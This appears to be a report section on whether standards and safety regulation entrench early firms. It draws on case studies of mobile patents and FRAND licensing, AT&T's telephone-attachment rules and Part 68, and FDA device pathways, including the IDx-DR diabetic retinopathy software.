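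Another possibility is that the committees choose well, but their choice then makes a technology more important than its rivals. Rysman and Simcoe (2007), in *Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard Setting Organizations*, studied 724 US patents that companies disclosed to four standards bodies between 1971 and 2006. The four did not include ETSI or 3GPP, but one was the International Telecommunication Union, which works mainly on telephone networks. Before disclosure, the patents already received roughly twice as many citations as an average patent from the same field and year, and afterwards their citations rose by a further 20 to 40%.

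"Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard-Setting Organizations" concludes that standards bodies pick technologies that are already important and may then make them more so. Part of the rise in citations after a patent is disclosed may only reflect the attention that disclosure attracts. But if the effect is even partly real, a company whose technology is chosen gets a lasting benefit beyond what the technology would have earned in open competition.

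Whether the public loses from this depends on how good the losing technologies were. Rysman and Simcoe point out that a committee's choice between comparable solutions can matter a lot to the companies but little to users. Committee influence may then decide who collects royalties without making phones noticeably worse. The patents that Kang and Bekkers describe, by contrast, can add to the cost of a phone without improving it.

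### Who kept their lead

Few of the companies that dominated GSM still dominate 5G, as the table below shows, which suggests that essential patents did not entrench the early leaders. The 3G figures come from Bekkers and colleagues, and the list of 5G patent leaders comes from IEEE ComSoc.

| Company | In the GSM cross-licence group | US patents declared essential to 3G | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
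| Motorola | Yes | 44 | Sold its network business in 2011 and split off its phone business, now part of Lenovo |
| Nokia | Yes | 48 | Sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014; still a major network supplier |
| Ericsson | Yes | 155 | Left phones in 2012; still a major network supplier and a 5G patent leader |
| Siemens | Yes | 18 | Left phones in 2005 and networks in 2013 |
| Alcatel | Yes | Outside the top 12 | Merged with Lucent, then bought by Nokia in 2016 |
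| Qualcomm | No | 208 | 5G patent leader and chip supplier |
| Samsung | No | 16 | Largest phone maker from 2012 and 5G patent leader |
| Huawei | No | Outside the top 12 | Major network supplier and 5G patent leader |

Motorola's decline was the steepest. Dahl (2022) reports that the company had a hit with its Razr phone in 2004, lost $4.3 billion between 2006 and 2009, and then prepared to spin off its phone division with more than 17,000 patents. By 2010 its biggest competitors were Samsung and Apple, and Apple had sold its first phone only three years earlier. Nokia, the world's largest phone maker for more than a decade, lost its lead just as quickly when customers moved to smartphones.

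A strong patent position therefore did not protect a company from making the wrong product. Apple was able to enter the market without one because it was rich enough to pay royalties, fight in court and buy patents from others. Kang and Bekkers note that companies without essential patents have been willing to spend billions of dollars on them, which a poorer newcomer could not have afforded.

The lead lasted longer in patents and networks than in phones. Ericsson and Qualcomm held the most patents in 3G and are still among the four leaders in 5G. Nokia continued to license its patents after it stopped making phones. The network equipment market still has only a handful of large suppliers, although the names have changed. Huawei and Samsung rose by taking part heavily in standard-setting, which suggests that the committees were open to determined latecomers with big research budgets but is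 less encouraging for small ones.

The standards gave the first companies an advantage that lasted perhaps ten or fifteen years in the product market and longer in licensing income. That is weaker entrenchment than the sceptics' theory predicts, but it still mattered to people buying GSM phones in 1996. Much of the later turnover among leading firms had nothing to do with the standards. Touchscreens and app stores did more to end Nokia's lead than any decision at 3GPP, and in a market without such a shock the early leaders might have lasted longer.

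### How well FRAND has worked

Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) licensing has done better at securing access to essential patents than at settling their price. Bekkers and colleagues judged in 2011 that FRAND policies generally prevented patent owners from systematically shutting others out, but that a company with no essential patents was still in a poor position. The large number of phone brands since then supports the point about access. But companies are more than five times as likely to sue over a declared essential patent as over a comparable patent.

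Some patent owners have threatened sales bans to get better terms. Motorola won a ban on some Apple products in Germany over a patent on GPRS, an early mobile data standard, even though Apple had already agreed to let a court set the royalty. In *Case AT.39985* (2014), the European Commission found that Motorola had abused its dominant position, but imposed no fine because the law had been unclear. A year later, in *Huawei v ZTE*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the owner must give notice and make a specific FRAND offer before it asks for a ban, and that the user must respond promptly and in good faith.

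Courts have since set licence prices themselves. In *Unwired Planet International Ltd v Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd & Anor*, an English court had to set the licence terms for a patent portfolio that Unwired Planet had mostly acquired from Ericsson. In a judgment of more than 800 paragraphs, the judge decided that a FRAND licence between the two companies would be worldwide, worked out the rates, and told Huawei to accept them or stop selling the infringing products in the UK. The UK Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2020. Chinese courts have claimed similar powers, and for a time some also ordered patent owners not to sue elsewhere. The EU challenged those orders at the World Trade Organization and won in arbitration in July 2025.

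Delay can also favour the phone maker. A company can sell phones for years without a licence, and if it loses in court it may owe little more than it would have paid at the start. Large companies can afford such a dispute on either side, but small phone makers and small inventors usually cannot.

In April 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation on essential patents. It would have set up an official register of them, had experts check samples, and required up to nine months of conciliation before most lawsuits. Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm, which earn large sums from licensing, opposed it, and car makers and many device makers supported it. The European Parliament approved a version in February 2024, but the member states never agreed on one. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Parliament voted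 that November to challenge the withdrawal at the Court of Justice. The EU entered 2026 with no specific law on essential patents, so negotiators and judges still had to decide which patents were essential and what they should cost in total.

### Interoperability and safety

Mobile standards exist mainly so that equipment from different companies works together. Any workable common choice is better than none, so a company whose proposal is rejected still wants the standard to succeed. A safety rule must also set how much protection people get, and companies may have a common interest in setting that level low. The telecoms studies measure who gained from the standards, so they provide little evidence on whether company-led committees choose enough protection.

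Mobile standards that set a level of protection had mixed results. GSM encrypted calls, which earlier analogue phones generally did not. But it also included a deliberately weaker encryption method for some export markets, which researchers broke in 1999. Every company that followed the standard in those markets sold phones with the same weakness.

The patent findings may not apply to safety rules that consist mainly of tests and documents, which are harder to patent. The committee findings should apply more easily, for example to the European committees that write AI standards, because influence on a committee depends on having the staff to attend and a finished proposal to bring.

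## Telephone attachments: an incumbent's safety rule and its replacement

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) wrote the safety rule for its competitors' products on the US telephone network by itself, whereas a company at 3GPP needs other companies' agreement before its design becomes the rule. AT&T headed the Bell System, which ran the long-distance network and served areas with more than 80% of the country's telephones. Its subsidiary Western Electric made telephone equipment. AT&T resembled an early compliant firm in that its own equipment already met any condition it set.

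### The ban on outside devices

AT&T set its terms in tariffs, lists of prices and conditions that it had to file with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). One clause banned any attachment "not furnished by the telephone company", and AT&T could cut off customers who ignored it. The stated reason was harm to the network, since a telephone sends electrical signals into lines that other people share. The Second Circuit appeals court's judgment in *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983) quotes AT&T's list of dangers. Wrong voltages could shock customers and repair staff, badly balanced or overly strong signals could put noise or other people's voices on the line, and faulty dialling signals could cause wrong numbers and billing errors.

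The ban also covered products that could do none of this. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto the telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the caller. Its makers complained to the FCC in 1948, after the telephone companies had told sellers and users that the tariffs prohibited it. The FCC sided with AT&T seven years later. It found no physical harm to the network but held that the muffled sound was a "public detriment".

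The D.C. Circuit's *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956) overturned that decision. The judges reasoned that a caller could muffle the sound just as much by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that only the two people on the line would notice. They held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". In a footnote, they added that it seemed "inherently unfair" for AT&T to sell its devices until the FCC stopped it, while competitors had to wait for the FCC's permission.

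AT&T then rewrote the tariff narrowly, and it still banned devices that linked the telephone network to another communications system. One was the Carterfone, a cradle that Texas inventor Thomas Carter had built to pass sound between a telephone handset and a two-way radio without wiring them together. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) found that it did no harm and struck down the tariff for banning harmless and harmful devices alike. AT&T had argued that a company responsible for the whole system must control every part of it. The FCC replied that AT&T could still keep out harmful devices and set reasonable technical standards for the rest.

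### What a competitor's customer had to rent

AT&T required its own hardware instead of setting technical standards for competitors' equipment. From January 1969 its new tariffs allowed that equipment, but any direct electrical connection had to run through a "protective connecting arrangement", a box that AT&T supplied, installed and maintained at the customer's expense. The box usually contained AT&T's own dialling circuit, so a customer with a competitor's telephone paid for dialling equipment twice.

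Twenty-nine parties responded to the filing, and many objected that it ignored the Carterfone decision. In *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), the FCC let the tariffs take effect but stated that it was not approving them. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson dissented, comparing AT&T's position to that of an electric company insisting on a monopoly on toasters.

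Litton, an electronics company, began selling business telephone systems in 1971. It sold key systems, which let small offices share several lines through buttons on each telephone, and PBXs, which are private switchboards. According to the Second Circuit, the box AT&T required cost about $6 a month, while a home telephone rented for about $1.25. That closed the home market to competitors, because the box alone cost more than AT&T's telephone. Litton estimated that the requirement raised its customers' costs by 18 to 35% for key systems and by 8 to 20% for PBXs. Systems from AT&T needed no box, so the requirement directly raised the costs of AT&T's rivals.

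Customers also had to wait for the box. In New England, AT&T allowed itself an average of 24 days to deliver it, but missed the promised date on 76% of requests, by an average of ten days. Illinois Bell complained to headquarters that it could not meet its dates because so many of the boxes it received were defective. An Ohio Bell executive asked how the company could keep requiring a device it could not provide. In some offices, AT&T's installers cut off the existing wiring at the wall before Litton's equipment went in.

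AT&T nevertheless supplied the boxes in large numbers. The online *History of Computer Communications* counts nearly a hundred kinds by 1974 and 160,000 units in use by July 1978. The rule made competition slower and more expensive but did not stop it.

### The risk to the network

In 1969 the FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent technical assessment. The Academy's fifteen-member panel included an AT&T assistant vice president and a vice president of Bell Laboratories, along with people from computer companies, research institutes and large telephone users. The panel's report, *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), supported AT&T's claim that uncontrolled connection would be harmful, and found that the tariff's limits on signals had a sound technical basis.

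The panel also found that engineers of ordinary competence could understand and apply written limits. Either AT&T's boxes or a properly enforced programme of standards and certification for equipment, installation and maintenance would therefore protect the network. AT&T later argued in court that the report had on balance favoured the boxes. But the accompanying letter did not rank the two methods, and described the choice between them as an economic and social one outside the panel's task.

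The panel had established that harm could happen, but nobody knew how often it did. AT&T conceded that it had no "statistically meaningful" data on actual harm. In 1973 it told the FCC that ordinary lines with customer-owned equipment produced over 25% more trouble reports than lines with only AT&T equipment. The Second Circuit noted that such figures measured effects on service and did not identify causes. AT&T officials admitted that the studies proved nothing. State regulators also studied 1,523 cases of trouble in 1973, but according to History of Computer Communications they had to ask AT&T for data.

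The evidence on the other side was stronger, though incomplete. About 1,600 independent telephone companies and some government agencies connected to the network without the box, and AT&T never proved a case of harm from a competitor's equipment. AT&T replied that faults such as crosstalk are fleeting and hard to trace, and that the box was preventing harm. Both points are fair, but the second does not explain why the unprotected connections caused no demonstrable harm either. In 1972 an AT&T director told management that the company had been unable to produce evidence of harm, and recommended dropping the requirement.

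### Part 68

In 1971 the FCC set up an advisory committee, with AT&T as a member, to study connection without the box. The FCC opened a formal rulemaking in June 1972. AT&T decided in March 1973 to oppose certification but stayed on the committee, because an internal memorandum had concluded that leaving would speed up a decision in favour of certification. That September AT&T's chairman, John deButts, publicly announced the company's opposition.

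The FCC adopted a registration programme in November 1975, as Part 68 of its rules. It set limits for the four dangers the 1970 panel had examined: hazardous voltages, excessive signal power, unbalanced lines and faulty control signals. Once a manufacturer had shown that a model met the limits and registered it, customers could plug in any unit of that model without AT&T's box. Unregistered equipment could still connect through a box. The FCC left out key systems and PBXs at first, added those with built-in protective circuits in 1976, and dropped the requirement for those circuits in April 1978.

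Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the programme in court. They argued that the states should regulate telephones because more than 97% of their use was for local calls, and that the FCC had no power to make telephone companies register their own equipment. They also warned that lost equipment revenue would raise the price of home service, which business equipment helped to subsidise. The Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) upheld the programme by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the challengers were trying to preserve the telephone companies' "private lawmaking authority" over independent manufacturers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 1977.

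Judge Widener's dissent makes the best case against the programme. The Bell System estimated that registration would cost it $94 million in the first year, and state regulators estimated that freer connection would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. In his view, the FCC had examined neither figure. The majority answered that the law did not require a full economic study first, and that the FCC had already cut the cost of registration by $250 million, according to the telephone companies' own figures.

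### Litton v. AT&T

Litton left the market in early 1974 and sued AT&T under antitrust law. After a five-month trial, a jury found that AT&T had filed the tariffs and opposed certification in bad faith, and had delayed supplying the boxes in order to hurt competitors. An internal AT&T report from early 1968, months before the Carterfone decision, was particularly damaging. In it, a task force rejected the idea of a box as "a redundant, artificial and economic barrier" to customers who wanted their own equipment, and recommended technical approval of all equipment.

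AT&T argued that Litton had caused its own failure. Four Litton executives had been indicted for bribery, and the company's bad debts came to almost 12% of its sales. But within about a year and a half, Litton had won nearly a quarter of all sales by AT&T's competitors. The jury awarded Litton $92.3 million, almost all of it for lost profits from 1972 to 1978. Antitrust law triples such awards, and the Southern District of New York's *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1985) gives the resulting judgment as $276,774,729.

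AT&T's main defence on appeal was that it had only taken a position before a government agency. US antitrust law generally protects companies that petition the government, even to hurt competitors, so a company can usually lobby for a rule its rivals cannot meet without facing antitrust liability. Two of the three judges on the Second Circuit panel held that filing a tariff was not a petition. AT&T had made the decision in its own boardroom and could have withdrawn the tariff whenever it liked, and its power to exclude competitors came from its control of the network.

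All three judges agreed that, even if AT&T had been petitioning, the protection does not cover a sham, and that the jury could conclude AT&T had no real hope of winning and wanted only to delay the decision. A separate doctrine barring damages over regulator-approved rates did not help AT&T either, because the FCC had expressly withheld approval and the dispute was over whether there should be any charge at all.

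The court had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton, so its judgment means that a jury could reasonably find bad faith, though another jury might not have. In a similar case brought by General Dynamics, District Judge Nordberg refused to hold AT&T to the findings from the Litton case.

### After registration

Part 68 removed a charge of about $6 a month for each box, which is the clearest measure of its effect on prices. It is less certain how much of that customers saved, because manufacturers had to meet the limits themselves, and the Fourth Circuit's majority expected this to raise their costs. The Litton trial's evidence on market entry consisted only of forecasts. Litton's expert estimated that without the box AT&T's competitors would have held 21% of the business market by 1978, and a General Electric study had predicted 30% by 1975. FCC commissioner James Quello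 said that consumers had benefited greatly from the wider choice of equipment, but he was judging his own agency's policy.

The effect of Part 68 is hard to isolate. It applied to the whole country, which left no comparison group, and other changes followed. The FCC stopped regulating the price of telephone equipment in the early 1980s, the Bell System broke up in 1984, and electronics became much cheaper throughout the period. Network harm before and after registration is even harder to compare because AT&T never had reliable figures for the earlier years.

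In 2000 the FCC proposed handing the technical criteria and equipment registration to private bodies. The proposal is indirect evidence that registered equipment had not been causing serious trouble. The new arrangements created the Administrative Council for Terminal Attachments, which two industry associations sponsor. Its members come from local and long-distance telephone companies, makers of telephones and network equipment, testing laboratories, and other interested parties. Accredited standards bodies write the criteria. The council publishes them but has no say over their substance, and it keeps the register of equipment. A manufacturer can have its equipment certified by a private body or declare conformity itself. Anyone who objects to a criterion can appeal to the FCC.

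### Telling the safety need from the barrier

Outside review helped because it separated two questions that AT&T had treated as one. The panel found that uncontrolled connection was dangerous, but that AT&T's box was not the only protection against it. Two Bell System executives were members, so the panel was hard to dismiss as hostile to the company. Third-party evaluation of AI models could help in a similar way.

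AT&T's 1969 tariff already set technical criteria for equipment that connected directly, but competitors whose equipment met them still had to connect through AT&T's protective box. Under Part 68, meeting the limits was enough, so manufacturers could choose their own designs, as they can under a pipe standard that specifies only the pressure a pipe must withstand.

The clearest sign of exclusion was that AT&T did not apply the requirement to itself. Two Atlanta hotels used the same brand of PBX from the same outside manufacturer. AT&T required a box at the one that had bought its system directly, but not at the one that leased its system from AT&T. Part 68 covered the telephone companies' equipment too, though the FCC exempted almost everything already in use. Judge Widener objected that AT&T's equipment had been on the lines for about a hundred years, so testing it served competition and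 not safety. But a common test also protects safety, because a company that must meet its own limits has less reason to make them needlessly strict and can't dismiss them as unworkable.

The case also depended on which rule applied while the FCC was deciding. AT&T's tariff took effect in 1969 without approval and governed business systems until registration covered them. By then, Litton had been out of the market for more than three years.

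## Medical devices: the first approval sets the test for later ones

Unlike a telephone maker after Part 68 took effect, the maker of a new kind of medical device often has no published limits to look up. The company works out suitable tests with the FDA, and those tests may then become the requirements for every later device of the same kind.

### Three routes to the US market

Congress gave the FDA general control over medical devices in 1976. The agency puts each type of device in one of three classes according to risk. Makers of most Class I devices only have to register with the agency. Class II devices usually need a notification called a 510(k), and Class III devices need premarket approval.

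For premarket approval, a company usually runs clinical trials and submits the results to the FDA with details of how it makes the device. The FDA then decides whether the evidence shows that the device is safe and effective. The approval covers only that company's device, so a competitor with a near copy must submit its own application and evidence.

A company that uses the 510(k) route picks a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market, and shows that its own device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the company must show with data that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device, which can then serve as a predicate for later ones.

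A new device without a predicate falls into Class III automatically, even if its risk is modest. The De Novo route, created in 1997, lets the maker request a lower class. Originally the maker had to file a 510(k) and be refused first, but since 2012 it has been able to apply directly.

| Route | What the maker must show | What a later competitor gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | This device is safe and effective, usually from clinical trials | No predicate; the competitor needs its own approval |
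| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to a predicate | One more possible predicate |
| De Novo | General rules plus special controls are enough to manage the risks | A new category, a predicate and a published list of special controls |

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) uses average cost estimates of $24 million for the 510(k) route and $75 million for premarket approval. These come from a 2010 survey of device companies, which had some reason to give high figures. But the gap is large enough that a De Novo decision can save later companies a lot of money.

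### IDx-DR and its trial

Doctors can best treat diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, when they catch it early. Patients often notice nothing at that stage, and fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye exams as often as doctors recommend. IDx, a company in Iowa, developed software called IDx-DR so that family doctors' offices could check for the condition. A staff member photographs the patient's retinas, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, without a doctor having to read the photographs. The FDA had never authorised an AI system that made a diagnosis on its own, so IDx had no predicate, meaning an earlier device to which it could compare its own.

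*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the application. IDx, which Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial. The FDA advised on the design, the statistical tests and the results that would count as success. A contractor locked the software before the trial and kept IDx from accessing the software or the results until the data were final.

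Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes who had never been diagnosed with retinopathy. Staff with no experience of eye imaging received four hours of training, then took two pictures of each eye with one camera model, the Topcon NW400. Professional photographers then took more detailed images. Three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the detailed images without seeing the software's results, and their majority decision was treated as the correct diagnosis.

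The software and the experts both reached a result for 819 patients. Of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy, the software caught 173, a sensitivity of 87.4%. Of the 621 without it, the software correctly cleared 556, a specificity of 89.5%. Partway through, the trial had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. Correcting for this changed the sensitivity to 87.2% and the specificity to 90.7%.

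IDx had discussed targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA, and the software beat both. The formal statistical test was easier, requiring only that the data rule out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%, which they did. The uncertainty range for sensitivity was about 82% to 91%, so the true figure may be a little under 85%. Another 40 patients had no usable expert grading, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Even that is higher than the 33% to 73% that ophthalmologists who examined patients directly had scored against the same grading scale in earlier studies.

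### The special controls

The FDA received the De Novo request on 12 January 2018 and granted it on 11 April. It created a category called "retinal diagnostic software device", put it in Class II and listed six special controls. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a regulatory consultancy's copy of the FDA's decision summary, shows how closely the list follows what IDx had submitted:

| What IDx submitted | What every later maker must provide |
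|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, description of the algorithms, image requirements, cybersecurity tests | Software documentation covering the same subjects |
| The trial, plus a study in which three operators used two cameras on the same patients | Clinical data on accuracy in realistic conditions, and on variation between users and cameras |
| A standard four-hour course for operators | A training programme on taking good images |
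| Tests of whether newly trained staff could take usable pictures | Tests of how the training affects users' performance |
| A protocol for deciding which software changes need a new 510(k) | A protocol for changes that could affect safety or effectiveness |
| Labels with warnings and trial results | Labels with similar warnings and a summary of the trial |

IDx's competitors therefore had to follow its practice. It is harder to say how much of the wording came from the company, because the FDA can change the controls an applicant proposes and the decision summary gives only the final version. A careful regulator would also have asked for most of these controls in any such product.

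*Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, in the online edition of the federal rules (eCFR), leaves competitors some useful freedom. It does not prescribe IDx's camera, its algorithm or the reading centre in Wisconsin. Makers must measure sensitivity and specificity and report the uncertainty, but the regulation sets no minimum for either.

### How EyeArt and AEYE-DS followed

Eyenuk, a Californian company, had started a trial of its own retinopathy software, EyeArt, before the FDA authorised IDx-DR. According to Innolitics' *EyeArt*, Eyenuk designed the trial for a De Novo application because it had no predicate, meaning an already authorised device to compare its software with. Once IDx-DR was on the market, Eyenuk instead filed a 510(k) with IDx-DR as the predicate.

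For its 510(k), Eyenuk analysed 655 of the 915 people who had been eligible for its trial. It left out, for example, patients from retina clinics and those with a recorded history of retinopathy. It did this to match the patients for whom it wanted to sell the product, which made the group much closer to the one IDx had studied. The same Wisconsin centre supplied the correct diagnoses for both companies' trials. Eyenuk also had to explain how EyeArt differed from IDx-DR. EyeArt worked with Canon cameras, gave a result for each eye instead of each patient, and separately detected retinopathy severe enough to threaten sight. The FDA accepted that the trial data supported these differences and cleared EyeArt on 3 August 2020.

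AEYE Health designed the trial of its software, AEYE-DS, after IDx-DR was authorised, and it resembles the IDx-DR trial more closely. Both trials used the same Topcon camera, newly trained operators, detailed professional images and an independent reading centre. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* includes the company's table comparing its results with those of IDx-DR.

| | IDx-DR (2018) | EyeArt (2020) | AEYE-DS (2022) |
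|---|---|---|---|
| Route | De Novo | 510(k), with IDx-DR as predicate | 510(k), with IDx-DR as predicate |
| People enrolled | 900 | 942 | 531 |
| Images of each eye | 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Sensitivity | 87.4% | 92.9% to 100%, depending on the group | 93.0% with one image, 94.7% with two |
| Specificity | 89.5% | 85.2% to 92.0%, depending on the group | 91.4% with one image, 88.6% with two |

The trials enrolled different patients, and only 57 people in the AEYE-DS analysis had the disease, so the table does not prove that the later products are better. But the results of the first device, IDx-DR, very probably became the pass mark for AEYE-DS. For AEYE-DS to succeed, the lower end of its range of uncertainty had to exceed 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. The lower ends of IDx-DR's ranges are 81.9% and 86.9% in the FDA's summary. IDx-DR itself had needed to exceed only 75% and 77.5%.

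The FDA can clear a device that misses the pass mark. When AEYE-DS used two images of each eye, the lower end of its specificity range was 85.2%, which was too low to pass. The FDA still cleared both ways of using it in November 2022. The company had argued that missing fewer cases justified a few more unnecessary referrals.

IDx was the only company in the category for almost 28 months. Innolitics' *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight authorisations in the category up to July 2026, held by four companies. The newest competitor, iHealthscreen's iPredict-DR, received clearance on 2 July 2026. Four companies in eight years is not many, but the category did not keep competitors out. Without it, each competitor would have needed a De Novo request or premarket approval.

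The first company kept one advantage, which was that it could reuse its trial data. When IDx, by then called Digital Diagnostics, updated its software in 2022, it tested the new version on data from its 2017 trial, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. Eyenuk and AEYE Health had to recruit hundreds of patients before they could enter the market.

### What going first costs

The FDA's formal review took 89 days for IDx's request and 143 days for EyeArt's 510(k), going by the dates in the agency's database. The FDA had given IDx-DR its "breakthrough" designation, which brings early and frequent advice, and IDx had settled the trial design with the agency before enrolling anyone. EyeArt's review fell in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. One pair of devices is poor evidence on whether going first is an advantage.

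Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, used FDA approvals of high-risk devices from 1977 to 2007 to compare the first device in each new product category with the second. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*, she also matched the approvals to data on the companies' finances and ownership.

Pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than the first followers, which implies about 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. By Stern's rough calculation, the delay costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

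One possible reason is that a new technology takes longer to understand. Another is that neither the company nor the FDA knows yet what an application for such a device should contain, such as which trials to run, what to measure and how to present the results. Stern tried to separate the two. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell substantially once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. FDAnews' *Regulatory uncertainty slows approvals of novel devices* gives her estimates of the reduction:

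| Type of device | Reduction in approval time after guidance |
|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents (tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug) | 6.6 months |
| Other stents for blood vessels | 5.5 months |
| Catheter ablation devices (which treat abnormal heart rhythms) | 4.9 months |
| Heart valves | 2.8 months |

Guidance tends to appear after the FDA has reviewed several applications, so some of the reduction may reflect the reviewers' growing experience. But experience alone did not remove the delay, since some later implantable defibrillators also took longer even though the FDA had been evaluating defibrillators for years.

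The pioneer therefore bears the delay of clarifying what the regulator requires, and its competitors benefit from that clarification. On approval time alone, a company would do better to come second. This is some evidence against the theory that companies seek to be first because regulators favour them. The pioneer may still profit from having the market to itself for a time, but Stern's figures do not measure that.

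Stern also found that small firms are less likely to be first in a new device category. This fits her explanation, since a large company can cover seven extra months from its other sales, while a start-up has to raise the money before it has sold anything. Small firms may avoid new categories for other reasons, such as the cost of research. If large firms usually go first, their tests will more often become the model for later applicants. IDx, a small company, was an exception, and its device carried a lower risk than those Stern studied.

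### Why the first drug is faster

For drugs, the order is reversed, and the first drugs for a disease went through review faster than later ones. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) found this in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, analysing 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Unlike most earlier researchers, they included drugs the agency had not approved. The finding supports the prediction of Carpenter's 2004 model. AIDS drugs are the clearest example. Political pressure for new treatments fell after the FDA approved AZT in 1987, and several later drugs took longer even though they were arguably better.

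The working paper attributes up to 70% of large companies' advantage in approval times to the two causes in that model, the FDA's familiarity with a company and the FDA's favour for early entrants. Familiarity alone accounted for 30 to 55%. Carpenter and colleagues also tested measures of political influence, including lobbying budgets, and found no consistent effect. In 2010, Carpenter and a larger group of researchers published a test of the early-entrant effect specifically and also found faster approval for early drugs.

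The two results are compatible because the first applicant has more to work out for a device than for a drug. By the period of this research, drug companies knew the basic form of an application, with controlled trials in patients and standard measures for many diseases, so the second company to treat a disease had little left to learn about procedure from the first. Devices are far more varied. A stent, a heart valve and a breast implant need different tests, and the first applicant in each category has to help work them out.

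Patients probably also had less reason to press for quick decisions on pioneer devices than on pioneer drugs. The drug researchers grouped products by disease, so their pioneer was often the first treatment patients had. Stern grouped devices by product category, so a pioneer could be a new product for a condition that already had treatments. Heart patients, for example, already had ordinary stents, bypass surgery and medicines when the first drug-eluting stent arrived.

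### Moving devices to a lighter class

The special controls and predicates in Class II make entry easier than premarket approval does. Rogers measured how much easier by comparing device types that the FDA had moved to a lower class on its own initiative with similar types that stayed in their class. He found that the two groups had followed similar trends before the moves. Manufacturers described the moves as unpredictable, so companies are less likely to have prepared for them.

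When device types moved from Class III to Class II, patenting and submissions to the FDA rose by about 200% relative to the comparison groups. Entry by companies with no approved device rose tenfold, and entry by companies that already sold other devices rose fourfold. Innovation grew most among small firms and those with the least regulatory experience. Prices for procedures that used these devices fell by 40%, measured in claims from one university hospital system. Some measures of injuries and deaths went up, but not by a statistically significant amount.

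Moves from Class II to Class I also increased the entry of new companies by about 200%. After these moves, reports of harm fell. Rogers attributes the drop to lawsuits, because FDA clearance often protects makers against claims of faulty design and Class I makers have no such protection. The drop was largest at big firms, which have more to lose in court than small firms that can go bankrupt. A November 2023 version of the paper reports the same pattern for innovation, entry and prices.

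The strict rules clearly shielded companies already selling those devices, since new companies entered and prices fell once the rules changed. This is entrenchment but not evidence of capture, because Rogers did not study whether those companies had asked for the strict class or fought to keep it. Every company with an approval had the same protection, not just the first to comply.

A tenfold increase in entry can be a small number of companies if hardly any had been entering before. Part of the price drop may reflect lower testing costs, which fell by about two-thirds. More importantly, the FDA chose these device types for lighter rules after watching how they performed in use, so the lighter rules were likely to be safe for them. Rogers's results are therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if the agency had put them in Class II from the start.

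*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) gives a reason to think that strict testing can be justified in the early years. Grennan and Town studied coronary stents between 2004 and 2013, when the FDA required proof that a stent worked and European bodies certified only its safety. European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average, and American doctors among 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

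Of the stents with FDA approval, 85% had a published clinical trial, compared with 20% of those sold only in Europe. European doctors also used a stent more, and more consistently, while it was going through American trials, which suggests that they valued the results. In the economic model that Grennan and Town fitted to these data, the American requirements were about as strict as they should have been, although by the sceptics' reasoning they look like a barrier to competition. The model also found that longer testing would have raised the total benefit in Europe by 5 to 8%. These results apply to one type of product at a time of rapid change.

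Both findings make sense if the value of testing depends on how much doctors still have to learn. A demanding trial is useful when nobody knows how well a new stent works. Ten years later, the same requirement may mostly keep competitors out. On this view, much of incumbents' protection comes from regulators being slow to relax a rule that was justified when they made it.

### When the predicate is weak

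A lighter class also has a risk that Rogers's averages may not show. In a 510(k), the FDA compares a device with its predicate, and the predicate may never have passed a demanding test. Devices already on sale in 1976 could serve as predicates without any review of their safety. Small differences can also add up along a chain of predicates. If each device could be one percentage point less accurate than its predicate and still count as equivalent, the tenth device after the original could be ten points less accurate than the original.

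The Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the US government on health, reviewed the 510(k) process in 2011 at the FDA's request. Its committee concluded that the process could not reliably show that a device was safe and effective, because Congress had designed it to establish similarity to earlier devices. It recommended a new system that would check devices both before and after they went on sale. The committee stressed that it was not calling the devices on the market unsafe. The FDA kept the 510(k) process and made smaller changes.

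Metal-on-metal hip implants show how the weakness can harm patients. In 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, without a clinical trial. Its metal ball rubs against a metal cup, which can release metal particles that damage the tissue around the joint. DePuy recalled the implant in August 2010, after a British registry found that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years.

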